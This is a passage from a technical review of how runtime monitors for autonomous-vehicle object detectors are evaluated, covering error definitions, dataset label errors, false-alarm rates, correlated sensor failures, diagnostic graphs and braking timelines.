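However, averaging can hide a missed object. Their detectors had two classes, vehicles and pedestrians. If a detector finds every vehicle but misses the only pedestrian in all ten frames, its average precision is 1 for vehicles and 0 for pedestrians. The mean is 0.5, so the ten frames count as a success.

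Keser and Knoll avoid this by marking a frame as an error if any vehicle or person has no correct box. But under their rule, missing one distant car counts the same as missing ten pedestrians. TRIM counts only road users missed within a corridor that extends 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to each side.

The table applies these rules to three invented scenes. Each scene stays the same for ten frames, and the detector makes no false detections.

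| Scene | mAP below 0.4 | Any object missed | Object missed in TRIM's corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector misses a car 80 metres ahead, the only object in view | Error (mAP 0) | Error | No error |
| The detector misses ten pedestrians crossing 15 metres ahead and finds five parked cars | No error (mAP 0.5) | Error | Error |
| The detector misses a pedestrian 7 metres to the left who is running towards the road, and finds another pedestrian and three cars | No error (mAP 0.75) | Error | No error |

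The mAP rule marks only the first scene, which is the least dangerous. TRIM's rule ignores the running pedestrian, who is still outside the corridor.

Smaller details of the rule matter too. TRIM's evaluation accepts boxes with scores as low as 0.1, so a pedestrian whose box scores 0.15 does not count as missed, even though a vehicle that ignores boxes below 0.5 would not respond to that pedestrian. Yatbaz and colleagues also varied the matching distance, normally 3 metres, between 1 and 4 metres. A stricter distance raised AUROC but left the false-alarm rate at 95% recall roughly unchanged, so a monitor's AUROC can improve because the evaluator changed what counts as an error.

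Comparing TRIM's AUROC of 0.704 with the 0.912 that Layer Feature Attention reached with DETR on KITTI does not show which monitor is better, because the two tests used different sensors, datasets, detectors and definitions of an error.

### Missing and wrong labels

All of these rules compare the detector's boxes with human labels, which also contain mistakes. Keser and Knoll show two KITTI images in which a warning from Layer Feature Attention counted as a false alarm, which they attribute to missing labels. The detector had found distant vehicles that the annotators had left unlabelled in one image and an unlabelled bicycle in the other.

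The examples only partly support this. The detector had found the unlabelled objects, so complete labels would not show them to be misses. The warnings would be right only if the detector had also missed other objects that the annotators left unlabelled.

Label errors can distort a monitor's score in several ways:

- The detector misses an unlabelled car and the monitor warns. The test counts a false alarm, although the warning was right.
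- The detector misses an unlabelled car and the monitor gives no warning. The test counts a correctly accepted frame, although the monitor missed an error.
- The annotators drew a box where no object is visible, and the detector rightly reports nothing there. The test counts a missed object, and if the monitor gives no warning, it also counts a missed error.

Some labeled boxes in KITTI contain no object. In *Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection*, Schubert, Riedlinger and colleagues confirmed 96 label errors in KITTI, 75 of which were boxes on background. KITTI's images come from video, and some labels stay in place for several frames after a bus has hidden the object.

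### How common label errors are

In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had people relabel four well-known datasets. Annotators first marked every possible object with a point, then drew boxes around the marked objects. At least 11 people judged the class of each box, which gave a probability for each class instead of a single label.

The table compares the old and new labels. The last two columns give missing labels as a percentage of the original labels. The loose count includes objects of any size with a class probability of at least 0.5. The strict count includes only objects at least 40 pixels tall with a class probability of at least 0.8.

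| Dataset | Original objects | Objects after relabelling | Missing, loose count | Missing, strict count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 39,597 | 63,348 | 57.4% | 2.4% |
| COCO | 36,781 | 51,487 | 44.1% | 7.3% |
| Pascal VOC | 31,561 | 34,262 | 11.6% | 2.4% |
| Cityscapes | 62,649 | 65,856 | 8.4% | 3.6% |

Most of the missing labels are for small or ambiguous objects. KITTI's high figure also includes objects in "don't care" regions, which the original annotators marked as containing unlabelled objects. Missing labels affect an evaluation much less if it leaves out these regions and very small objects.

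Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, examined pedestrians in 1,497 KITTI images, which originally had 896 pedestrian labels. They found 228 pedestrians with no label and 156 with a badly placed one, counting only people at least 25 pixels tall and outside the "don't care" regions. The number without a label ranged from 42 to 683, depending on the minimum size, the agreement they required and the regions they included.

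Cars have similar gaps. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* describes a correction by hand of 97 KITTI images.

This 2026 paper reports that reviewers added 430 boxes, 425 of them around cars, most of which were distant, heavily hidden or cut off by the image edge. The reviewers also adjusted 494 boxes and removed 41.

New labels can greatly change detectors' scores. On KITTI, the average precision of RT-DETR fell from 78.5 to 27.3, while that of Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary detector, rose from 29.2 to 39.4. The two detectors changed places there, although Penquitt and colleagues describe the rankings as largely stable across the datasets. They suspect that detectors trained on KITTI had adapted to its original labels. A monitor trained on those labels could also adapt to them, learning which objects the annotators tended to skip.

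### How researchers find label errors

Checking every image by hand is slow, so most methods use a detector to select suspicious labels for people to review. Schubert and colleagues compute the detector's training loss, which is high wherever the detector's output and the labels disagree. A confident "car" box with no matching label has a high loss, and so does a label on a spot that the detector classifies as background.

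A review of the 200 most suspicious cases in each dataset found real label errors in 47.5% of those from KITTI and 15.5% of those from BDD. The figures were 61% for COCO and 71.5% for Pascal VOC, where the search covered only boxes without a matching label.

These percentages show how many of the top suggestions were right, not how many of the label errors the method found. Penquitt and colleagues could measure both with their new labels. On COCO, the loss method found 31% of the errors, and 14% of its suggestions were right. Ranking the detector's unmatched boxes by confidence found 51%, and 38% of its suggestions were right. This simple ranking had the best F1 on all four datasets, although the loss method had to use a different detector. The loss method had done far better on errors that Schubert and colleagues inserted into BDD themselves, with an AUROC of up to 0.963.

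Some datasets have too many errors for a full count. Kang and colleagues, who built the Fixy system, searched 46 scenes of the Lyft driving dataset by hand and found label errors in 32 of them. Those scenes contained so many individual errors that the researchers could not measure what share Fixy had caught.

Searching with a detector also misses some label errors. In the study of KITTI pedestrians, the boxes from YOLOX covered only 186 of 330 known label errors, and those from Cascade R-CNN covered 260. If both the annotators and the detector overlook a pedestrian, the search will not find the missing label. A monitor most needs to catch these misses, so people should search at least a sample of the test images completely.

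Quick corrections can make the labels worse. Penquitt and colleagues found that asking 11 people only whether a box contained a pedestrian introduced several hundred new errors. Asking separately whether the object was human and what it was doing gave better labels, especially when people gave extra answers for disputed boxes. The most careful version took about 125 seconds of human work per box, not counting the time to draw the box.

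### Dividing the data

The test images must also be different enough from the training images. TRIM's test scans came from separate recordings, but in their single-frame study, Rahman and colleagues split KITTI's images at random. Since these images come from video, a test image may have a nearly identical neighbour in the training set, and the monitor can do well by recognising the street.

The BDD experiments used only one frame per video, which avoids putting similar images from the same video in both training and testing. The monitors had lower AUROCs on BDD than on KITTI. Similar images in KITTI's training and test sets may explain part of the difference, but KITTI's uniform daytime conditions may also make the task easier.

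### TRIM's results as numbers of frames

TRIM's test set has 6,019 frames, of which 918 contain an error. At 95% recall, the monitor catches 872 of these and misses 46. Its false-alarm rate is 0.759, so it also flags about 3,870 of the 5,101 error-free frames. Only 872 of its roughly 4,740 alarms, or 18%, are correct.

The table repeats the calculation for other thresholds.

| Error frames caught | False-alarm rate | Error frames missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right | Share of all frames flagged |
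|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.759 | 46 | 3,872 | 18% | 79% |
| 90% | 0.642 | 92 | 3,275 | 20% | 68% |
| 80% | 0.502 | 184 | 2,561 | 22% | 55% |
| 50% | 0.239 | 459 | 1,219 | 27% | 28% |

Errors occur in 15% of frames, so flagging frames at random would be right 15% of the time. An alarm at the 95% setting raises the probability of an error only from 15% to 18%. The absence of an alarm changes the probability more, lowering it to 3.6%, because 46 of the 1,275 frames that the monitor accepts contain an error.

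The test set covers 50 minutes of driving at two frames per second. At 95% recall, the false alarms add up to about 32 of those minutes. At 99% recall, every version of the monitor flags 92% to 95% of the error-free frames, which is little better than flagging everything.

Counting frames also doesn't show how long each error lasts. The 46 missed frames could be 46 separate half-second errors or one car that the detector misses for 23 seconds. An evaluator would have to group consecutive frames into events to tell these apart.

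In *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) propose reporting a monitor's safety gain (the safety it adds), residual hazard and availability cost. At 95% recall, TRIM reduces the share of all frames with an unflagged error from 15.3% to 0.8%, but the vehicle loses the use of three quarters of its good frames. In the runway experiments by Dario and colleagues, the detector made errors on about 20% of the images. All their monitors together rejected about half of those images, at an availability cost of about 0.3.

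### What happens when errors are rarer

The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on how common errors are. If *p* is the share of frames with an error, *r* the monitor's recall and *f* its false-alarm rate, that share is *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). Suppose a better detector makes errors in only 1% of frames, and the monitor keeps the same recall and false-alarm rate. In 10,000 frames, the monitor catches 95 of the 100 errors and raises about 7,500 false alarms, so about one alarm in 80 is correct.

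| Share of frames with an error | Alarms right at 95% recall | Alarms right at 80% recall | Alarms right at 50% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.25% | 18% | 22% | 27% |
| 1% | 1.2% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| 0.1% | 0.13% | 0.16% | 0.21% |

On TRIM's test set, a monitor with 95% recall would need a false-alarm rate of 0.17 for half its alarms to be right. If 1% of frames had an error, it would need a rate just under 0.01. With a better detector, the monitor's recall and false-alarm rate would probably change too, because the remaining errors may be harder to recognise.

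Errors may well be rarer on ordinary roads than in TRIM's test. The creators of nuScenes picked its scenes by hand to include dense traffic, rare objects and potentially dangerous situations (Rønnestad, Ceccarelli and Montecchi, 2024, *Validation of Safety Metrics for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*).

When errors are common, a weak monitor can score well on the area under the precision-recall curve, which Rahman and colleagues reported alongside AUROC. Random guessing scores roughly the share of frames that contain an error. On KITTI, a monitor trained on BDD scored 0.822 on this measure, while one trained on KITTI itself scored 0.712. Yet the BDD-trained monitor had a much lower AUROC, 0.587 compared with 0.846. The BDD-trained detector did worse on KITTI, so many more frames counted as failures. Scores that ranked those frames no better than chance still reached 0.74 to 0.82 on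 the precision-recall measure, which suggests that roughly three quarters or more of the frames were failures.

### Choosing a threshold

The right threshold depends on how much worse a missed error is than a false alarm. Suppose one missed error frame is as bad as ten false alarms. With TRIM's counts, the 95% setting is then as bad as 46 × 10 + 3,872 = 4,332 false alarms, and the 90% setting is as bad as 92 × 10 + 3,275 = 4,195. Both are better than having no monitor, which is as bad as 9,180 false alarms, or flagging every frame, which is as bad as 5,101.

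If a missed error is as bad as 100 false alarms, the total penalty is 8,472 at the 95% setting and still 5,101 when every frame is flagged. The vehicle would therefore do better by never relying on the detector than by relying on it whenever TRIM gives no warning. A monitor this weak is useful by itself only if missed errors are moderately worse than false alarms.

These calculations assume that the developer can hit the chosen recall exactly. Yatbaz and colleagues used the test results to find the thresholds for 95%, 90% and the other recall levels, so the monitor can achieve those levels, but a threshold set beforehand may not reach the same recall. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, the monitor's recall had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points over three training runs, although its AUROC hardly changed. A developer therefore has to set the threshold for each trained monitor on separate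 data, then report the recall it reaches on the test set.

### Weighting errors by danger

So far, every error frame has counted equally. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2023), in *Evaluating Object (Mis)Detection From a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, give each object a weight between 0 and 1 according to how critical it is to detect. They developed the weights to compare detectors, but the weights could also apply to the errors a monitor misses.

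The weight combines the object's present distance, the closest distance at which it will pass if neither vehicle changes speed or direction, and the time until that closest point. Each quantity *x* has a limit *Z* and gives a partial weight of 1 − (*x*/*Z*)², or 0 beyond the limit. The total weight is 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)(1 − *c*), where *a*, *b* and *c* are the partial weights, so one high partial weight makes the total high.

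In one of their examples, Ceccarelli and Montecchi use limits of 30 metres for distance, 20 metres for the closest approach and 8 seconds for time. With these limits, a car that is 25 metres away and will pass at a distance of 7 metres in 3 seconds has partial weights of 0.31 for distance, 0.88 for the closest approach and 0.86 for time. Its total weight is 1 − 0.69 × 0.12 × 0.14, or about 0.99. If the same car were moving away, the last two partial weights would be 0 and the total would be 0.31.

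Suppose the scene contains the approaching car, with a weight of 0.99, a car 25 metres away that is leaving, with a weight of 0.31, and two distant cars with a weight of 0. A detector that misses only the approaching car has an ordinary recall of 3/4. Its safety-weighted recall is 0.31/(0.31 + 0.99), or 0.24, if it estimates the positions and speeds of the others correctly. If it misses one of the distant cars instead, its ordinary recall is still 3/4, but its safety-weighted recall is 1.

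Ceccarelli and Montecchi compared nine detectors on nuScenes using 1,500 combinations of limits. The ranking differed from the usual one in 1,425 combinations when a box had to lie within 4 metres of the object, and in 567 when it had to lie within half a metre. Because the ranking depends heavily on the limits, an evaluator should fix them before seeing the results.

The weights also rest on debatable assumptions. A car 28 metres ahead that travels at the same speed as the vehicle has a weight of only 0.13, although it could brake suddenly. A car on a direct collision course has a weight of 1 even if the collision is minutes away.

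Rønnestad and colleagues compared these weights with a measure that depends on a path planner. The planner predicts the vehicle's future positions once from the labelled objects and once from the detected ones, and the measure is the difference between the two predictions. In one scene at a junction, they deleted the detector's box for the nearest car. Safety-weighted recall fell from 0.998 to 0.720, but the planner-based score improved slightly. Over 894 frames without added errors, the planner-based score had a rank correlation of only 0.32 with a score that combined safety-weighted recall and a similarly weighted precision. Rønnestad and colleagues recommend using both measures.

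To apply the weights to a monitor, an evaluator could give each error frame the weight of the most critical object the detector missed. Suppose there are ten error frames, eight with a weight of 0.1 and two with a weight of 0.9. A monitor that flags all of them except one of the 0.9 frames misses 10% of the error frames but 35% of the total weight (0.9/2.6). TRIM's corridor is a cruder weighting, with a weight of 1 for every road user inside it and 0 for everyone outside.

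### A checklist for published results

The table lists what a reader needs to know about a monitor's reported performance, with the answers for two monitors from earlier sections.

| Question | TRIM at 95% recall | Layer Feature Attention, DETR on KITTI |
|---|---|---|
| **Label:** What counts as an error, and how complete is the ground truth? | A road user missed in the corridor ahead; completeness not measured | Any vehicle or person missed; KITTI has known gaps |
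| **Prevalence:** What share of the test frames contain an error? | 15.25% | Not reported; probably more than half |
| **Split:** Could near-copies of the test frames be in the training data? | No, separate recordings | Possibly; 60/20/20 division of images from video |
| **Threshold:** Did the evaluator set it before seeing the test results? | No, chosen to reach 95% on the test set | Not reported |
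| **Missed errors:** What share of the error frames got no warning? | 5% (46 of 918) | 21% |
| **False alarms:** What share of the error-free frames got a warning? | 76% (about 3,870 of 5,101) | Not reported |
| **Frames rejected:** What share of all frames did the monitor flag? | 79% | Not reported |

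## Combining checks, and the errors none of them can see

Every monitor misses some errors, so developers combine several. A second monitor helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses, and that depends on why each one fails.

### What a shared cause does to the numbers

Suppose a detector misses 1 object in 100, and a monitor overlooks 1 in 10 of those misses. If the two failures are independent, 1 object in 1,000 (0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001) gets neither a box nor a warning.

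Now suppose half the misses come from a cause that also makes the monitor fail, such as fog that hides the object and weakens the activations the monitor reads. The detector misses 1,000 of 100,000 objects. The monitor overlooks all 500 misses in fog and 50 of the other 500, which leaves 550 unflagged misses, or 5.5 per 1,000 objects.

Assuming independent errors, a second monitor of the same quality would reduce the figure from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. But if it also fails in the fog, 505 misses still go undetected, only 45 fewer than with one monitor. Adding more monitors that fail in the fog cannot bring the total below 500.

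A developer who tests only in clear weather would measure the 1 in 10 but miss the 500. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) mentions standard models for dependent failures, such as the beta-factor model, which uses the share of failures that have a common cause (one half in this example). That share is hard to estimate when failures are rare.

The correlation *ρ* between two systems' failures is another measure of dependence. It is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if the systems always fail together. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, show that if two systems each fail with a small probability *p*, both fail with a probability of about *ρp* + *p*². With *p* = 0.01 and *ρ* = 0.5, this is 0.0051, about 50 times the probability of 0.0001 for independent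 failures. Even with a correlation of 0.01, a second system can reduce failures at most a hundredfold, however reliable the two systems are.

Proving that the correlation is low enough takes about as much test data as proving directly that the whole system is safe. This undermines a common argument for redundancy, that developers can test each part separately and multiply the results.

Gottschalk and colleagues also trained pairs of small image classifiers and found correlations of 0.57 to 0.74. Using different architectures for the two networks barely changed the correlation, but training them on different images lowered it from 0.71 to 0.58 for handwritten letters. These were simple networks with high error rates, so the numbers may not apply to object detectors.

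### How often detectors miss the same objects

Measurements on real detectors also show strong dependence. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* records which of 187,544 labelled objects in nuScenes a camera detector and a lidar detector each found. The table's "if independent" column is the product of the two miss rates.

| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
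|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% |
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% |

The overall figures correspond to a correlation of about 0.4. Part of this comes from distance, because both sensors have trouble detecting faraway objects. Within 10 metres the correlation is only about 0.16, but the two detectors still miss the same object nearly twice as often as independent detectors would.

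The share of one detector's misses that the other finds is a more useful figure for a monitor. Within 10 metres, the lidar detector found 72% of the objects that the camera detector missed, and the camera detector found 67% of those that the lidar detector missed. Over all distances, these shares fell to 42% and 22%. Bicycles were the worst of the five classes listed, with 46% missed by both detectors.

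The miss rates are high partly because a box had to overlap the labelled object by at least 0.3 when seen from above, so a camera box at the wrong distance counts as a miss. The study did not separate results by weather or lighting, so it doesn't show how the overlap changes in fog or at night.

Detectors that share one camera image have even more in common. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, compared detectors on 2,000 images from the driving simulator CARLA, counting both missed objects and false detections as errors. The errors shared by YOLOv8n (a convolutional network) and RT-DETR (a transformer) amounted to 9.6% of all objects and false detections combined. For independent detectors with the same total number of errors, the figure would have been at most about 3.4%.

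With five different models, the proportion of errors common to all fell to 4.4%, compared with 9.7% for one model using five cameras mounted side by side. Pairs within the YOLO family shared about 15% of errors, while FCOS and SSD shared only 7.1%, although SSD was the weakest of the five models. But models with different designs did not always make different errors. SSD and YOLOv5n shared 15.8%, the most of all 21 pairs.

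Hard scenes are one likely reason for this. *HiBug2* (2025) grouped images by common features and found the 10% of groups on which each of four detectors did worst. The detectors' worst groups overlapped by 86% on average, compared with 31% for three image classifiers.

Average precision shows none of this, because it scores each detector separately. *Differences in Detection* (Theodoridis, Schilling and Maucher, 2026) therefore counts the objects that both detectors found, that only one found, and that neither found. In its comparison of two versions of Mask R-CNN, the weaker version found some objects that the stronger one missed. A developer choosing a second detector as a monitor needs this count more than the second detector's average precision.

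### Diagnostic graphs

When two outputs disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement does not show which. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) presents a method for identifying which outputs are wrong from many comparisons at once.

A perception system consists of modules, such as a camera detector or the software that fuses the sensors' results. Each module produces an output, and each module and output has a list of possible faults. A diagnostic test checks one or more outputs, usually by comparing two of them, and either passes or fails. The diagnostic graph links every test to the faults it can reveal. It also records known relations between faults, for example that a wrong output implies a fault in the module that produced it.

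The pattern of passed and failed tests is called a syndrome. A system is *κ*-diagnosable if every syndrome points to exactly one set of faults, provided that no more than *κ* faults are present. How large *κ* can be depends on how the tests behave:

- An "OR" test fails whenever at least one of the outputs it compares is wrong.
- A "Weak-OR" test does the same, except that it may pass when all of them are wrong, since they may be wrong in the same way.
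- A "Weaker-OR" test may pass whenever there is a fault. It never fails without one.

For Weak-OR tests that each cover two possible faults, Antonante and colleagues use a result from research in the 1970s on computers whose processors test one another. If *N* is the number of possible faults, the system is *κ*-diagnosable under three conditions:

1. *N* is at least 2*κ* + 1.
2. Each possible fault is covered by at least *κ* tests.
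3. For every whole number *q* from 0 to *κ* − 1, any group of *N* − 2*κ* + *q* possible faults shares tests with more than *q* possible faults outside the group.

### Three sensors and one pedestrian

For example, a car might have a camera, a radar and a lidar, each with its own detector, and one test for each pair of detectors. Each detector's only possible fault is missing the pedestrian ahead. With *N* = 3, the first condition allows *κ* = 1. Two tests cover each detector, which satisfies the second condition. For the third, *q* can only be 0, so each group contains 3 − 2 + 0 = 1 detector. That detector shares tests with two others, which satisfies the condition. The system can therefore identify any single fault.

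The table shows the syndromes when the pedestrian is really there. The last column gives the smallest set of faults that would explain each one.

| Detectors that miss the pedestrian | Camera–radar | Camera–lidar | Radar–lidar | Smallest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Pass | Pass | Pass | No fault |
| Camera | Fail | Fail | Pass | Camera |
| Radar | Fail | Pass | Fail | Radar |
| Lidar | Pass | Fail | Fail | Lidar |
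| Camera and lidar | Fail | Pass | Fail | Radar |
| All three | Pass | Pass | Pass | No fault |

When the camera and lidar both miss the pedestrian, the syndrome is the same as when only the radar misses it. The smallest explanation is that the radar has reported something that isn't there. If the vehicle therefore ignores the radar, it discards the only correct reading, as would a majority vote. A simpler monitor that warns whenever any test fails would still give a useful warning. If all three detectors miss the pedestrian, neither kind of monitor warns.

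Identifying two faults requires at least five possible faults in the graph, for example five detectors compared with one another. But the theorem does not account for how likely the faults are, and five detectors do not help if fog disables three of them together.

### Finding the faulty part in practice

Antonante and colleagues tested several ways of inferring faults from a syndrome. The deterministic method finds the smallest set of faults that explains the failed tests. A second method uses a factor graph, a model of how probabilities depend on one another, to find the most likely set. It learns from labelled examples how often each fault occurs and how reliable the tests are. The researchers also trained graph neural networks to predict the faults directly.

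The factor graph's standard test model handles shared errors badly. Suppose a camera–lidar test has a 90% chance of revealing a fault in either output, and each correct output has a 5% chance of causing a false alarm. If both outputs are correct, the test passes with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90. If only the camera is wrong, the probability is 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.095, and if both are wrong, it is 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01. Under this model, the test is least likely to pass when both outputs are wrong, but two detectors that miss the same pedestrian agree, so the test passes.

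The experiments used Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, in a simulator. The camera, lidar and radar detectors and the fusion software each produced a list of obstacles. Each list could have three kinds of fault: a missing or ghost obstacle, a position more than 2.5 metres off, or a wrong class. These three faults in each list, plus one in each of the four modules, made 16 possible faults at each moment. Eighteen tests compared the lists in pairs. The table shows how often each method was right about individual faults, and how often it was right about whether there was any fault.

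| Method | Individual faults | Any fault |
|---|---|---|
| Factor graph | 93.3% | 76.7% |
| Best graph neural network for individual faults | 92.8% | 76.7% |
| Suspect the less reliable part of each failed test | 92.4% | 89.1% |
| Smallest explanation | 91.1% | 89.1% |
| Suspect everything in each failed test | 84.9% | 89.1% |

With 16 possible faults, an accuracy of 93.3% still means about one wrong verdict at each moment. The factor graph found about 67% of the active faults, and 85% of the faults it reported were real. Its lead over a fixed ranking of the sensors by reliability was less than one point. The simple rules were better at warning that something was wrong, because the factor graph sometimes treated a failed test as a false alarm. These rules may be enough for a developer who doesn't need to identify the fault.

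The theoretical guarantee also depends on optimistic assumptions about the tests. Antonante and colleagues calculated that their system could identify up to five faults with OR tests and three with Weak-OR tests, but none with Weaker-OR tests. Weaker-OR tests are the easiest to build, and the experiment's deterministic method assumed them.

In a further simulation, two sensors miss the same deer as it crosses the road ahead of the car. At first the radar detects the deer and the camera does not, so a test fails and the monitor warns 7.19 seconds before the collision. As the car approaches, the deer leaves the radar's field of view and enters the lidar's. The lidar also misses it, so the camera and lidar lists agree, every test passes and the warning stops. The warning returns only when the radar detects the deer again.

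Antonante and colleagues suggest that the test could keep track of the deer over time, since an obstacle that leaves one sensor's view has probably not vanished. A later paper, *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025), predicts what the outputs would be under each possible fault, and uses the robot's movement, through its control commands, to make the faults easier to distinguish.

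### What cameras, lidar and radar lose

Different types of sensor fail for different physical reasons, so pairing two types works better than pairing two cameras of the same kind. The table follows the 2026 review by Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*.

| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness or glare | Loses detail and contrast | Largely unaffected, has its own light source | Largely unaffected |
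| Fog | Loses contrast | Shorter range and fewer points | Little affected |
| Rain or snow | Drops on the lens hide parts of the scene | Scattered light and fewer points | Little affected |
| Dirt on the sensor | Blocks the view | Blocks the laser | Weakens the signal |
| Difficult surfaces | – | Absorbent surfaces return no echo | Reflections create ghost objects |

At night, lidar can check a camera well. Fog degrades both, so their agreement is weaker evidence, and radar becomes the more useful check. Radar reflections are common near metal barriers and in tunnels, so a second sensor has to confirm radar detections there.

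Some faults spread from one sensor to another or affect several together. A splash of mud can cover more than one sensor, and a strong laser, such as another vehicle's lidar, can permanently damage a camera's pixels. If vibration or heat shifts a sensor slightly, its detector may find every object but report the wrong positions. Its detections then disagree with those from another sensor, although neither detector has missed anything.

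### Deciding which sensor to believe

A vehicle needs a rule for when its sensors disagree. It can accept an object if any sensor reports it, if most do, or only if all do. Suppose each of three sensors misses 1 object in 100 and reports a phantom in the vehicle's path in 1 frame in 1,000. If the errors are independent, and phantoms in the same frame appear in the same place, the three rules give these results.

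| Rule | Objects missed | Frames with an accepted phantom |
|---|---|---|
| Any sensor | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000 |
| At least two | 3 in 10,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 |
| All three | 3 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |

At ten frames per second, the first rule accepts a phantom about every 33 seconds, compared with every 100 seconds for a single sensor. A vehicle that braked each time would be unusable. Requiring all three sensors to agree almost eliminates phantoms but triples the number of missed objects. If the sensors' misses had shared causes, the first rule's miss rate would be much higher than the figure in the table.

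In the simulator experiment by Nagao and Machida, combining detectors sometimes lowered accuracy. RetinaNet alone had a mean average precision of 0.588. Accepting every object reported by any of five models gave 0.563, and requiring all five to agree gave 0.410. The best result in that series, 0.609, came from a vote among four models that required at least two to agree. No voting rule can correct an error that all the models share.

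The rule can also depend on the situation. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps* suggests trusting the camera for pedestrians and traffic cones that return fewer than five lidar points. But the camera alone had found only 54% to 67% of the objects in these groups, so this preference is weak. When the researchers added a map of each sensor's reliability to existing fusion detectors, mean average precision rose by 0.1 to 1.3 points.

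A monitor can also limit its cross-checks to objects that could affect the vehicle's path. This should remove many needless alarms, because Kaul and colleagues found that 65% to 93% of the errors they examined fell below their thresholds for requiring significant braking or steering. However, a wrong estimate of an object's position or speed could cause the monitor to ignore a dangerous object.

### Are extra sensors worth it?

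The strongest argument for a second type of sensor is that it can detect objects the first one cannot. A camera cannot record a pedestrian lost in glare, however well its detector is trained, but a lidar or radar may still detect that person. In the nuScenes figures, each of the two detectors found around 70% of the other's misses at close range, where a miss is most urgent. In the deer simulation, only the radar provided a warning.

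However, each sensor adds cost, needs calibration and introduces its own errors. When sensors disagree, the vehicle also needs a rule for resolving the conflict, and a poor rule can make it less safe than it would be with one good sensor. Tesla removed radar from its cars. Combining sensors also helps less with small and distant objects, which both sensors tend to miss.

*From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) argues that designers should judge redundancy by the abilities and failure conditions it covers, not by the number of sensors. Coverage may also differ between regions around the vehicle. The deer crossed a part of the road that the radar couldn't see, so the car briefly had only two of its three types of sensor covering that area.

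Fusing camera and lidar data in one network can improve detection, but the output then depends on both sensors, so neither remains as a separate check. Possenti and colleagues point out that fusion may also hide a failing sensor, because the combined result can stay good without showing which input has degraded. Keeping a separate detector for each sensor preserves the comparison but requires more computation.

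### Looking for errors that every check misses

Detectors can share causes of error that are not physical. Using three types of sensor does not help if none of their detectors has a class for the object, or if all of them were trained on labels with the same gaps. A pedestrian behind a van is also hidden from all the sensors on the car.

Comparing outputs cannot reveal these errors, so developers need evidence from outside the system, such as complete human labels or a simulator that records where every object is.

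Developers can also create shared failures deliberately. Possenti and colleagues released software with 94 routines that add faults to recorded data (41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar), each at four levels of severity. To test a camera–lidar check, a developer could add fog to both recordings of the same scene and count how many labelled pedestrians disappear from both outputs. Adding fog to only one recording at a time would make the check look far better, because the other sensor would still detect most of the pedestrians.

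## Warning in time and responding safely

A correct warning prevents a collision only if enough road is left to act on it. After the detector makes an error, the monitor must detect it, software must select a response, the vehicle or a person must carry it out, and the brakes must stop the car.

### From the error to a standstill

Suppose a car is driving at 90 km/h, or 25 metres per second, towards a broken-down van in its lane, and the detector stops detecting the van in low sun. The monitor checks ten frames per second and warns after three suspicious frames in a row. The table shows how long each step takes and how far the car travels during it, first with automatic braking and then when the driver has to brake. The times are assumptions, and real ones vary widely, especially the driver's.

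| Step | Automatic braking | Driver brakes |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor recognises the error | 0.3 s, 7.5 m | 0.3 s, 7.5 m |
| The software chooses a response | 0.1 s, 2.5 m | 0.1 s, 2.5 m |
| The alert reaches the driver | – | 0.2 s, 5 m |
| The driver looks up, understands and presses the pedal | – | 2.5 s, 62.5 m |
| The brakes build up force | 0.2 s, 5 m | 0.2 s, 5 m |
| The car brakes to a standstill | 4.2 s, 52 m | 4.2 s, 52 m |
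| Total | 4.8 s, 67 m | 7.5 s, 135 m |

The braking distance is *v*²/(2*a*), where *v* is the speed and *a* the deceleration, here 6 m/s². On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², the distance grows from 52 to 78 metres.

If the van is 100 metres away when the error begins, automatic braking stops the car 33 metres short of it. If the driver has to brake instead, the car travels 82.5 metres before it brakes at full force, and it hits the van at about 73 km/h.

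For the driver to stop in time, the alert must come at least five seconds before the car would reach the van at constant speed. If it comes one second before, the car hits the van before the driver's foot reaches the pedal. Even automatic braking would then only slow the car to about 71 km/h by the time it hits the van.

Waiting for several suspicious frames filters out some false alarms, but the car keeps moving during the wait. At two frames per second, the rate in the TRIM experiment, three consecutive frames span one second, during which the car travels 25 metres.

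### Slowing down, handing over, stopping and calling for help

Slowing down is the mildest response, and the car can begin it before anyone knows whether the warning is right. If the car in the example brakes gently, at 2 m/s², from the moment the alert reaches the driver, it needs 107 metres to stop instead of 135, and would hit the van at about 34 km/h instead of 73. If the warning proves false one second later, the car has slowed by only 7 km/h.

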